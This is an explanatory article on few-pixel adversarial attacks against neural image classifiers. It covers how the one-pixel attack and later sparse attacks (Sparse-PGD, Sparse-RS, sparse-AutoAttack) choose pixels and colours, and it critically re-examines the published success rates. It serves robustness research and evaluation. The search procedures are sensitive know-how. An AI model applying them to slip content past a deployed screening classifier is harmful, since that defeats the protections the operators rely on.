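# Few-pixel attacks on image classifiers and the dispute over their practical importance

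## What a sparse adversarial example is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which calculate the label in many arithmetic steps, using constants (the weights) set by training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label while a person would still give the right one. In a sparse adversarial example, the alteration is limited to a few pixels, sometimes just one, though each of those pixels may change completely. Researchers agree that such pictures exist, but disagree about what they show about classifiers and whether anyone who runs a classifier should worry.

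### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Two collections of test images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, are used very often. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so each picture has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and networks often take its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 pixels each. One pixel is therefore about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.002% of an ImageNet image, so image size matters a good deal when judging a claim that changing one pixel was enough to fool a classifier.

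The network uses this list to compute one score, called a logit, for each label. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the network picks the label with the highest one. Suppose a network has only three labels and gives a photograph of a cat the scores 3.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck. Softmax turns these into about 72%, 27% and 1%, so the network labels the photograph "cat".

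The margin measures how safely the right label wins. It is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among all the others, or in symbols

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), with the maximum taken over every label j other than y,

where x is the image, y its correct label and f the scores. Here the margin is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0. If a changed pixel moves the cat score to 2.2 and the dog score to 2.5, the margin is −0.3 and the label becomes "dog". *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a recent paper on sparse attacks, defines success in exactly this way: the attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero. The margin also shrinks before the label flips, so an attacker who can see the scores knows whether a failed attempt was a step in the right direction.

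### Many pixels by a little, or a few by any amount

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe an adversarial example as an input that is close to the original under some distance and yet gets a different label. Everything hangs on the distance. With no limit at all the attacker could swap the cat for a photograph of a dog, and the classifier would be right to call it one. Three distances dominate the literature:

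- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. A limit on it lets the attacker touch every pixel, each by a little.
- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line length: square every change, add the squares, take the root. It stays small when many numbers change slightly.
- The ℓ0 distance counts the positions that changed and ignores by how much.

An attacker can change every pixel slightly or a few pixels a lot. In a mid-grey colour image of two by two pixels, each of the twelve numbers is 0.5. One attacker adds 0.05 to all twelve. Another changes only one pixel, from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0, 0.5), a strong pink.

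| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0, in pixels | ℓ0, in colour channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 added to every number | 0.05 | 0.17 | 4 | 12 |
| One pixel turned pink | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |

A limit of 0.1 on the ℓ∞ distance allows the faint brightening but not the pink pixel, while a limit of one changed pixel allows only the pink pixel. The ℓ2 distance is a poor guide to which kind of change was made, because on a picture of realistic size it can be nearly the same for both. Shifting all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.66, and turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1.73.

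The last two columns of the table differ because one counts whole pixels and the other counts single colour values, or channels. The pink pixel counts as one pixel but two channels because only its red and green values changed. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed. They contrast this with the attack that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which counts each channel separately. A limit of 30 allows any change to 30 pixels under the first count, but under the second it allows a change to all three channels of ten pixels, or to one channel in each of 30. Carlini and Wagner do not think it is meaningful to consider an attacker who can alter a pixel's red but not its green, and such an attacker is hard to picture. In what follows, ℓ0 distance counts pixels unless colour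 channels are named, and the pixel budget, k, is the largest number of pixels the attacker may change.

A sparse attack can change a pixel by any amount that keeps each of its values between 0 and 1, the range required for a valid image. The change can be easy to see, like a pink dot on a grey wall. The argument for calling such a picture adversarial is that a viewer knows it still shows a wall.

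The changed pixels of a sparse adversarial example may lie anywhere in the image, whereas an adversarial patch is a connected region, usually easy to see, whose contents the attacker chooses to mislead the model. Both leave most of the image unchanged, so the ℓ0 distance applies to both, but their sizes differ. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 2,500 pixels, though it covers only 5% of an ImageNet image. For the same number of pixels, scattering gives the attacker more freedom, because a connected block is one of the possible arrangements. A patch has the practical advantage that someone can print it and stick it on an object. Because of these differences, evidence about one kind of attack is weak evidence about the other.

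### What the attacker wants and knows

A claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The distance limit defines what an attacker who edits image files can do.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder, and how hard depends on the target. A cat, for example, is presumably closer to "dog" than to "truck". Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. Papernot and colleagues also list a more modest aim, which is to lower the classifier's confidence in its answer.

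Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which show how quickly each score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, or not even those. When the outputs are visible, it matters whether they include probabilities or only the winning label, because a label alone doesn't show that an attempt nearly worked. In a transfer attack, an attacker who can't see the weights trains his own model, called a surrogate, attacks it, and tries the resulting images on the real target. Carlini and Wagner cite the success of transfer attacks in earlier work to defend their assumption of full access, since hiding the weights may not keep an attacker out.

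### Two ways of keeping score

Papers report their results mainly as a success rate or as robust accuracy, and the same run can look much more alarming under one measure than the other.

The success rate is the share of attacked images whose label the attack changes. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly both before and under attack. If a classifier labels 600 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attacker tries those 600 and flips 120, the success rate is 20% (120 of 600) and robust accuracy is 48% (480 of 1,000). A reader may conclude from the first figure that the classifier held up fairly well and from the second that it fails more often than not, although 400 of the 520 failures were errors it made without the attack.

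A success rate also can't be interpreted without knowing which images it includes. If the attacker starts from all 1,000 images and counts every one that ends up with a wrong label, the 400 that the network had already misclassified count as successes, and the rate rises from 20% to 52%. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) includes already misclassified images in one of its CIFAR-10 experiments and excludes them from another.

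Both figures also depend on the attack as much as on the classifier. An attack may fail on an image because no harmful change exists or because the search did not find one, so robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true value. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the stated budget alters the label of a given image.

### How the idea developed

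Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would make a classifier assign it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it. The resulting changes made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, label a whole set of ordinary photographs "ostrich", although the altered photographs looked the same as the originals.

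In one comparison, they added random noise to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until people could hardly read the digits. A classifier still got 51% right, but carefully chosen changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero. A general weakness to noise therefore can't explain these failures. They described them as "blind spots", pockets around an ordinary image that random sampling would rarely hit.

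In 2015, Papernot and colleagues turned from changes spread over the whole picture to changes measured by ℓ0 distance, the number of pixels altered. Their attack uses the network's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output responds to each input, to pick pixels that raise the target label's score and lower the rest. It picks two pixels at a time and sets them to full brightness. They tried to turn each of 30,000 MNIST digits into each of the nine other digits and succeeded 97.1% of the time, changing on average 32 of the 784 pixels, or about 4%, in the successful cases. They also tested whether people still see the original digit, the half of the definition that many papers take for granted. With up to about 14% of the pixels changed, well above the attack's 4% average, paid volunteers named 90% of the digits correctly, against 95% for untouched ones. Above 14%, the figure fell to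 71%.

In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) changed a single pixel without using gradients. They picked a pixel at random, set it to an extreme value and checked whether the label changed. On CIFAR-10, at their most extreme setting, almost 80% of randomly chosen pixels were each enough to change the label of an image the network had classified correctly. This figure is weak evidence about attacks with valid images because, as they acknowledge, some of the values lie outside the range a valid image can hold. The experiment is closer to a test of how a network responds to invalid input. They then used a more careful search that stayed within the valid range but needed more pixels, around 0.5% of an ImageNet photograph.

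Su and colleagues then focused on the one-pixel limit, using an evolutionary search instead of blind guessing. They credit Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan with the idea but write that the earlier work had no quantitative results for it, which is ungenerous because the 2016 paper plots success on four image datasets. The 2017 paper nevertheless gave the attack its name, and most later argument about sparse examples starts from it.

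### The two claims in dispute

Two claims run through this literature, often in the same paragraph of the same paper.

Changing a few pixels can change the label a classifier assigns, which shows that classifiers are more brittle than their accuracy on ordinary test images suggests. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) drew a stronger conclusion from earlier work on changes too small to see, suggesting that even classifiers with excellent test results are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels.

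The other claim is that this brittleness endangers people who rely on deployed systems. Papernot and colleagues give the standard example in their introduction, a driverless car that fails to stop because someone has slightly altered a stop sign, though their experiments used scanned digits. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) goes further, saying that a single changed pixel can "reliably" cause confident errors in fields including medical diagnosis and autonomous driving. The founding experiment does not support "reliably", since the attack of Su and colleagues failed on about five in six ImageNet photographs. The review also criticizes the field's overuse of toy benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with its own opening claim.

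The claim about models and the practical claim could each be true without the other. A network may be extremely sensitive to the exact values of three pixels, but this may be of no use to someone painting a road sign, because the camera sets the pixel values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so a reader who knew that might not be surprised by a network's failures. The weakness would still let a banned picture through on a website that screens uploads with a classifier, because the uploader controls every pixel.

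## The one-pixel attack and what its figures show

An attacker who may change one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image has about 17 billion options, because the image has 1,024 pixels and each can take 16.8 million colours. That is too many to try one by one, so Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a general-purpose search method that keeps a pool of guesses and combines them to make new ones. The attack is black-box and needs only the probabilities that the network returns.

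"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" went through more than one revision, and its figures changed considerably. Most of the figures below come from a later version, and those from the November 2017 version are labeled with that date.

### How the search works

Each guess, or candidate, consists of five numbers: the column x and row y of a pixel, and its new red, green and blue values. To attack an image, Su and colleagues start with 400 random candidates. Every position is equally likely, and the colour values come from a bell curve centred on 128 with a standard deviation of 127, so about a third of them fall outside the 0 to 255 range. This favours extreme colours from the start.

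For each candidate, the program recolours the pixel, runs the altered image through the network and records one probability. In a targeted attack, this is the probability of the chosen wrong label, which the search tries to raise. In an untargeted attack on ImageNet, it is the probability of the correct label, which the search tries to lower.

Every candidate then gets a child. The standard rule of differential evolution is

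child = r₁ + F × (r₂ − r₃)

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are three different candidates picked at random from the pool, and F, which sets the size of the step, is 0.5. The child competes only with its own parent, and the better of the two stays. Because of these one-on-one contests, one good candidate can't quickly crowd out the rest. The search runs for up to 100 generations (75 in November 2017) and stops early if the probability passes a preset threshold.

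Suppose the picture shows a cat and the attacker wants the label "dog". One candidate puts the colour (200, 40, 90) at column 12, row 20, and the network then gives "dog" a probability of 0.22. The program draws three other candidates and computes the child (all these numbers are invented):

| | x | y | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 10 | 18 | 250 | 10 | 60 |
| r₂ | 14 | 25 | 180 | 90 | 200 |
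| r₃ | 8 | 21 | 220 | 50 | 120 |
| Child | 13 | 20 | 230 | 30 | 100 |

The child recolours the pixel next to its parent's, in a brighter red. It replaces its parent if "dog" now gets 0.31, but not if "dog" gets 0.20. The same happens for the other 399 candidates, and then the next generation begins. As the candidates cluster around a promising pixel, the differences between them shrink, so the steps automatically become finer.

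The formula in the paper has a plus sign between r₂ and r₃ where the standard rule has a minus. This is almost certainly a misprint, since Su and colleagues call it the usual formula. In the example, coding the rule as printed would give the child (21, 41, 450, 80, 220), a pixel outside the 32 by 32 image with a red value above the allowed maximum.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Su and his co-authors attacked three small networks with designs from around 2014, All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. The networks labelled between 85% and 88% of ordinary test images correctly. The attacks used two sets of images. One was a version of CIFAR-10 distributed by the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, with altered and noisier images. The other was the original CIFAR-10 test set, from which they used only images that the network under attack had classified correctly.

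| Network | Success rate, Kaggle images | Success rate, original test images |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| NiN | 72.85% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% |

The rates on the original images are between a third and a half of the Kaggle rates. The ranking also changes, with VGG16 the hardest to fool on one set and AllConv on the other. Images that the networks already misclassified can account for only a small part of the gap. If the printed accuracies hold for the Kaggle images, at most about one in seven was already misclassified. Even if the attack had succeeded on all of those, removing them would still leave success rates of 64%, 69% and 57%. The paper's wording also suggests that the network's own prediction served as the true label on the Kaggle images. In that case, a misclassified image would not have counted automatically as a success, though it was probably easy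 to attack.

The counting method doesn't explain the difference in rates either. On the Kaggle images, the untargeted rate is the share of images for which at least one of nine targeted attacks worked, one for each wrong label. Nine attempts could succeed more often than one, but the researchers tried both methods on the original images and got similar rates: 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% from sets of nine targeted attacks on 300 images, against the rates in the table from single untargeted attacks on 500.

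This leaves the alterations in the Kaggle images, some small changes to the networks, and a smaller search. For the original images, the researchers cut the pool to 300 candidates and the limit to 50 generations, or 15,000 queries. They justify this by saying that attacks on the Kaggle images always succeed early, but they also report that the average attack on those images took between 12,400 and 20,000 queries. Perhaps the search often continued after the label had changed, to raise the wrong label's probability to the threshold. If it didn't, the shorter search missed some successes, and the success rates for the original images are somewhat too low.

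I̶n̶ any case, the rates on the original images are the ones to quote for how often one pixel breaks a correct classification.

The one-pixel attack succeeds on roughly a quarter to a third of images, with a margin of error of four percentage points due to sample size. Yet the revised paper says, in the caption to a table that lists rates of 35.20% and 31.40%, that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images". The November 2017 version made the same claim above rates of 73% and 66%, and it seems to have been left in when the numbers changed.

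The attack succeeded much more often when it could change a few more pixels. On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate on AllConv from 68.71% to 86.53%, and changing five raised the rate on NiN from 72.85% to 86.34%.

### Random guesses, queries and colours

To test whether differential evolution helped, the researchers also changed random pixels to random colours. On the Kaggle images this fooled AllConv 49.70% of the time, NiN 41.72% and VGG16 15.57%. Differential evolution raised the success rate by only 19 percentage points on AllConv, compared with 48 on VGG16. For AllConv and NiN, the random result is arguably more striking, because it means an attacker needs hardly any skill to find a pixel that fools the network in many of these images.

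Random search's success on half the images would be remarkable after 100 blind guesses, but much less so after 80,000. The description is inconsistent about the number. It gives the random search 100 tries per image, then puts both methods at 80,000 evaluations.

A later experiment makes the lower number believable. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, took successful attacks and moved the same colour to a randomly chosen pixel of the same image. The label still changed in 4.9% of cases on LeNet, a small early network, and in 3.1% on ResNet, a much deeper one. If every random guess had a 3% chance of changing the label and the guesses were independent, at least one of 100 guesses would succeed about 95% of the time. The true chance would be lower because real images differ in how many harmful pixels they have. The experiment also used only images on which the original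 attack had already succeeded.

The full search takes many queries, on average 16,000 for AllConv, 12,400 for NiN and 20,000 for VGG16. An attacker who ran all nine targeted searches to the limit on a resistant image would send 360,000 queries. That is easy to run on one's own computer, but it is a lot to send to someone else's service.

On the CIFAR-10 networks, the attack changed each colour channel of the pixel by an average of 123 to 145 steps out of 255. Swapping one random colour for another would change each channel by 85 steps on average, so the search tends to choose extreme colours. Su and colleagues present the small number of changed pixels as a way to hide the attack, which makes sense for a large photograph. But when a 32 by 32 image is enlarged enough for a person to recognise the object, the changed pixel is usually easy to spot.

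### Results on ImageNet

For larger images, the attack was tested on AlexNet and succeeded on 16.04% of 150 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures. That figure is slightly off, since 24 of 150 is exactly 16.00%. Because the sample is small, the standard error is about 3 percentage points (√(0.16 × 0.84 / 150)), which gives a 95% interval from about 10% to 22%.

The search also covered these images far more thinly. Each is 227 by 227 pixels, which gives about 51,500 positions, fifty times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. To save time, the researchers kept the limit of 40,000 queries, so the search couldn't try every position even once. It may well have missed some of AlexNet's one-pixel weaknesses, so 16% is a minimum for those 150 pictures.

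In successful attacks, AlexNet gave the wrong label an average probability of only 22.91%. This figure was low partly because the top label among 1,000 can have a small probability, and partly because the search lowered the correct label's probability without targeting a particular wrong label. A typical success therefore left AlexNet's probability spread over many labels, which is a milder failure than a confident mistake. A system that rejected low-confidence answers would have caught many of these cases.

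Morshed and colleagues compare a 68% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 16% on ImageNet and attribute the drop to larger inputs and richer features. Much of the drop comes from the choice of CIFAR-10 figures. AlexNet, the ImageNet classifier, labelled only 57% of ordinary images correctly. If the images it already misclassified had automatically counted as successes, the rate would have been above 40%, so they clearly weren't automatically counted. The rates on the original CIFAR-10 images, 23% to 35%, are a closer comparison, and the upper end of AlexNet's interval nearly reaches 23%.

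Image size probably makes some difference. When Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan changed single random pixels in STL-10 images, which are 96 by 96 pixels, they found fewer harmful pixels than in CIFAR-10 and suggested that the higher resolution was the reason. For ImageNet they changed 50 pixels at a time. But neither experiment supports a fourfold drop due to size alone.

### Where 70.97% and 97.47% come from

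Many readers will have seen different figures for the attack, which say that it fools networks on 70.97% of images with 97.47% confidence. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, repeats both. They come from the November 2017 version of the paper, where the success rates were 73.80%, 73.04% and 66.08%. The 70.97% is the mean of these rates, and the 97.47% is the mean of the three confidence figures.

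The high confidence is due in large part to the stopping rule. In that version, the search continued until the wrong label's probability exceeded 99% or the generations ran out. An attack that had already changed the label with a probability of 60% would therefore keep raising that probability. The researchers later lowered the threshold, and the average confidence on the Kaggle images fell to between 65% and 79%. On the original images it was between 54% and 60%. The drop is little evidence about the networks, since the search ended sooner. The 97% figure is therefore the confidence a prolonged search can reach on the images where it succeeds, not how confident a network typically is when one pixel first changes its answer.

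The 2017 text describes its images only as the CIFAR-10 test set. They were probably the Kaggle images, because the success rates are close to the later Kaggle rates and about two to three times the rates on the original images.

The revised abstract replaced 70.97% with 67.97%, which is the mean of the Kaggle rates quoted in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), 68.71%, 71.66% and 63.53%. The later table has 72.85% for NiN instead of 71.66%, which would make the mean 68.36%, but the abstract kept the old average. The 0.4-point difference hardly matters, but leaving out the word "Kaggle" when citing the figure can mislead readers. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024), a paper about planting hidden triggers in training data, gives 67.9% as the success rate on CIFAR-10, which a reader would naturally take to mean the standard test set, where the rate is less than half as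 high.

### Which labels change into which

An attacker who changes one pixel usually cannot make the classifier assign a chosen wrong label. On the Kaggle images, a targeted attack on a randomly chosen image and wrong label succeeded 17% to 23% of the time, so the attack could produce about two of the nine wrong labels for an average image. On the original images, the targeted success rate was only 3.56% to 6.00%.

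Some pairs of classes are much easier to confuse than others. Su and colleagues could often get a cat classified as a dog but hardly ever as an automobile. Both one-pixel examples printed by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also involve similar classes, with a cat classified as a dog and an automobile as a truck. One would expect this if the attack mostly works on images that are already close to the boundary between two classes.

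The pairs are also roughly symmetric, so if the attack easily turns cats into dogs, the reverse is usually easy too. On NiN, however, it often turned ships into other classes but seldom turned other classes into ships. On the original images, it frequently turned ships into airplanes but rarely did the reverse. Su and colleagues suggest that the shape of the boundary, and the distance of ordinary images from it, could produce this asymmetry. They also note that the exceptions differ between networks, and conclude that an attacker would find them hard to exploit.

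I would hold the details loosely, because the counts are small.

Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs of original and target class. Targeted attacks on the original images succeeded 96 times on AllConv, 133 times on NiN and 162 times on VGG16, an average of between one and two successes per pair. The cat and dog pattern makes sense and appears in both sets of images, but a claim about any single unusual pair is based on only a few images.

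In one case, the researchers could make AllConv assign a picture of a dog to any of the nine other classes, with close to 100% confidence, by changing a different single pixel for each class. They call such cases rare.

### Later tests with one pixel

Vargas and Su reran the attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the original search settings. They counted a success only if the network had classified the image correctly before the attack. The attack succeeded on 2,934 images with LeNet (59%) and 1,638 with ResNet (33%). Because they used ten times as many images as before, the sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points. If the 5,000 include images that the networks had already misclassified, the success rates among correctly classified images are higher, especially for the less accurate network.

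The ResNet result is the most useful figure for the attack. It comes from a large sample, it counts only images the network classified correctly before the attack, and ResNet is still used. It also falls within the range of the earlier results on the original images, so greater depth alone did not protect the network. However, two of the three original researchers ran the test, so it is not an independent check.

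Most tests on larger images allow more than one pixel to be changed. *Pixle* (2022) includes an attack labelled "OnePixel" in its comparisons, but it changes five pixels. This attack succeeded on 64.7% of CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18. With a ResNet-50, it succeeded on 47.7% of ImageNet images but only 21.0% of images from TinyImageNet, a collection of smaller pictures. The higher rate on ImageNet runs against the simple rule that larger images are safer, though the networks for those two datasets had also learned different sets of labels. *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) allows 25 pixels. The smallest budget in the main tests of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* is five pixels on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. Because an attack labelled "one-pixel" may change more than one, the number of pixels needs checking before results are compared.

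Morshed and colleagues report a 91% success rate for a one-pixel attack on an IBM model that detects dividing cells, a sign used in grading cancer, in images of breast tissue. They say the model's confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.10, and that the reverse change, from normal tissue to dividing cells, was harder. One table applies the 91% to images that changed from "mitosis" to "normal", and another applies it to reduced confidence in cancer, so it isn't clear that the label changed in every counted success. The task also differs greatly from ImageNet classification, since it has only two labels and uses small image patches.

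There is little evidence on current designs. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies published up to February 2026 and found almost no standardized one-pixel tests on vision transformers, networks that divide an image into tiles and learn how the tiles relate. Nearly all the studies used older convolutional networks, which combine information from small, overlapping neighbourhoods of pixels. The reviewers warn against concluding from this gap that newer networks are either safer or weaker. The rates of 23% to 59% on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images come from small networks tested between 2017 and 2019, and the 16% rate on ImageNet comes from a 2012 network.

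## How attacks choose which pixels to change

An attacker who can change only one pixel can try every position in a small image, but this quickly becomes impractical as the budget grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 single pixels, about 520,000 pairs and about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20. The number of 50-pixel sets in an ImageNet photograph has 171 digits. The attacker must also choose a colour for each pixel, and the best colour for one may depend on which others have changed.

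No attack searches every possible set of pixels. Most shortcuts use the gradient to pick promising pixels, but the gradient is a much worse guide for few-pixel attacks than for attacks that change every pixel slightly.

### Why the usual method breaks down

The standard attack under an ℓ∞ limit is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves every colour value a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, then projects the result, which means replacing it with the nearest image that respects the limit. This is easy under an ℓ∞ limit, because the program only has to cut each oversized change back to the maximum. (Some attacks raise the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the correct label's probability falls, instead of lowering the margin. The explanations here use the margin.)

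A pixel budget makes it harder to search for an attack gradually. If two images are both within an ℓ∞ limit, so is their average. But if two images each change a different set of 20 pixels, their average can change up to 40, which exceeds a 20-pixel budget. A program that gradually blends one good set of changes into another must therefore pass through images that exceed the budget.

The size of each change also makes the gradient less reliable, because the slope at one point predicts the effect of small steps better than large ones. Suppose a greyscale pixel is black (v = 0), and the margin depends on its new value v as 1 − 2v + 3v². The slope at v = 0 is −2. If the pixel changes to v = 0.05, the slope predicts a margin of 0.90, close to the true margin of 0.91. If the pixel changes to white (v = 1), the slope predicts a margin of −1, a successful attack, but the true margin rises from 1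 to 2, which moves the classifier further from a mistake.

### Picking pixels greedily

Papernot and colleagues' 2015 attack, usually called JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack), picks pixels one pair at a time instead of evaluating whole sets. This is fast, but a poor early choice permanently uses up some of the pixels the attack is allowed to change.

In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tested an adapted JSMA that changes the pixels with the largest gradient contributions. With 50 pixels changed per ImageNet photograph, the VGG network misclassified 42.6% of images. A black-box version, which had to estimate the gradient from the network's outputs, did better, at 49.6%. The two versions may have had different settings, but the result suggests that following the exact pixel ranking closely has little value.

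### Treating the boundary as flat

SparseFool replaces the curved boundary between two labels with a flat approximation. According to *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025), the attack then favours changes with a small ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes.

When the boundary is flat, the smallest change in ℓ1 distance that reaches it alters few values. Suppose the margin is 1.0, and changing each of three colour channels by the full amount would lower it by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. The smallest ℓ1 change alters the first channel fully, which removes 0.8, and the second by 0.4 of its range, which removes the remaining 0.2. The third stays the same. The smallest ℓ2 change would be spread over all three channels.

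The calculation is only as accurate as the flat approximation, which can be useless for large changes. SparseFool also looks for a small change without working to a fixed budget, and it counts changed channels instead of changed pixels. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) reports that trimming SparseFool's results to a set number of pixels drastically reduces its success.

### Projecting onto the budget

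*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduces PGD0, a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) with a different projection step. After a gradient step that alters many pixels, PGD0 keeps the k largest changes and restores the other pixels to their original values. If k is 2 and four pixels have changed by 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, it keeps the first two changes.

This enforces the pixel budget exactly, but it favours pixels already selected. A selected pixel keeps the change it has built up, while a restored pixel starts again from zero at each step, so it can replace a selected pixel only if its change in that one step exceeds the selected pixel's total change. That may be why Zhong and Liu found that PGD0 tends to get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that small adjustments can't improve.

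### A smooth stand-in for the count

Gradient methods cannot minimize the ℓ0 distance directly. It counts the changed values, and each value's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 with any change and then stays constant, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. *σ-zero* (2024) describes an attack that replaces the count with a smooth approximation. The attack lowers the margin until the label changes, then reduces the approximate count, and goes back to lowering the margin if the correct label returns.

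Heshmati and colleagues use a stand-in of the same general kind in their own attack. A change of size x counts as

1 − exp(−x² / 2σ²)

where σ controls how sharply the function separates changed values from unchanged ones. With σ = 0.1, a change of 0.5 counts as almost exactly 1, a change of 0.1 as 0.39 and a change of 0.01 as 0.005. The function has a slope, so gradient descent can push small changes towards zero. As σ shrinks, the sum over all values approaches the true count.

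The σ-zero attack has no budget and minimizes the number of changed channels, not pixels, so tests with a fixed pixel budget put it at a disadvantage. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counted a σ-zero result as a success only if it happened to fit within the budget. Even so, σ-zero was about as strong as that paper's own attack on two of the five ImageNet models at 50 pixels.

### Learned masks and groups of pixels

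Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, separates the choice of which pixels to change from the choice of colours. It represents the change to an image as a product, δ = p ⊙ m, where p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel and the mask m is 1 where the change applies and 0 elsewhere.

The program can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones gradually, so it gives every pixel a continuous score and selects the k highest. For example, if the budget k is 2 and four pixels have scores of 0.90, 0.40, 0.38 and −1.00, the mask selects the first two. If a gradient step raises the third score to 0.41 and the others don't change, the third pixel replaces the second. Unlike in PGD0, an unselected pixel keeps its score between steps, so the score can rise over several steps until the pixel is selected.

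Selecting the k highest-scoring pixels has no useful derivative, so the program leaves that operation out when it calculates how to update the scores. It updates the colours by moving each channel a fixed step in a direction set by the sign of the gradient.

Zhong and Liu run two versions. One refines the current set of selected pixels by updating only their colours. The other updates colours across the whole image, weighted by the scores, so that a pixel already has a promising colour when it enters the set. If the set stays the same for three steps without success, the program draws new random scores.

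The same method can change pixels in groups. The program scores possible positions of a shape, such as a row, a square or a letter, and the mask covers every pixel under the selected shapes. The budget then limits the number of shapes. When shapes overlap, the number selected may be slightly higher than the minimum needed to cover the same pixels. In a simulation with squares of 3 by 3 pixels, Zhong and Liu found that the number selected was within about 5% of the minimum for budgets below five squares.

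Heshmati and colleagues use their smooth count to produce grouped changes. If the three channels of a pixel form one group, changing all three adds about as much to the count as changing one. If the groups are overlapping windows of neighbouring pixels, changing several pixels in the same window adds less than changing the same number scattered across the image. Grouping is meant partly to show which regions of an image a network depends on, since scattered dots are hard to interpret.

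### Random search that keeps only improvements

Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, is a black-box attack that needs only the network's scores. It picks k random pixels and sets each of their channels to 0 or 1, which gives each chosen pixel one of eight extreme colours. It then swaps some of these pixels for random new ones, with random extreme colours, and computes the margin. If the margin has fallen, it keeps the swap. Otherwise it discards the swap and tries another.

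Early swaps replace a large part of the set, and later ones replace only a pixel or two. The search therefore explores broadly at first and makes fine adjustments later, as differential evolution does when the differences between its candidates shrink.

The method worked better than every gradient attack in Croce and colleagues' ImageNet comparison. When allowed to change up to 150 pixels, it fooled VGG on every photograph that the network had classified correctly. It needed a median of 25 queries, but a few difficult images needed far more and raised the average to 171.

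Part of the explanation is that an attacker doesn't need the best set of pixels. Croce and colleagues prove a result for a simplified classifier with a linear score and inputs that are all 0 or 1. If there are d inputs and any k of the m most harmful ones will do, the expected number of queries is below

(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k).

Random search is efficient when harmful pixels are plentiful. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, and testing each one separately takes about 150,000 queries. Random search needs fewer than about 9,000 queries on average to find 50 of the 5,000 most harmful values. If the 50 must come from the 500 most harmful, that upper limit rises to about 99,000 and most of the advantage disappears.

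### Why the standard test runs several attacks

Zhong and Liu combined Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS into sparse-AutoAttack, which has become the usual way to measure robustness to attacks with a pixel budget. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) calls it the most powerful sparse attack. Sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, with up to 10,000 steps each. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to fool, and an image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail.

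The combination is useful because the attacks fail on different models. Zhong and Liu tested models that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns to classify attacked images correctly by training on them. Sparse-PGD was stronger on models trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes, and Sparse-RS was stronger on those trained against ℓ∞ or sparse changes.

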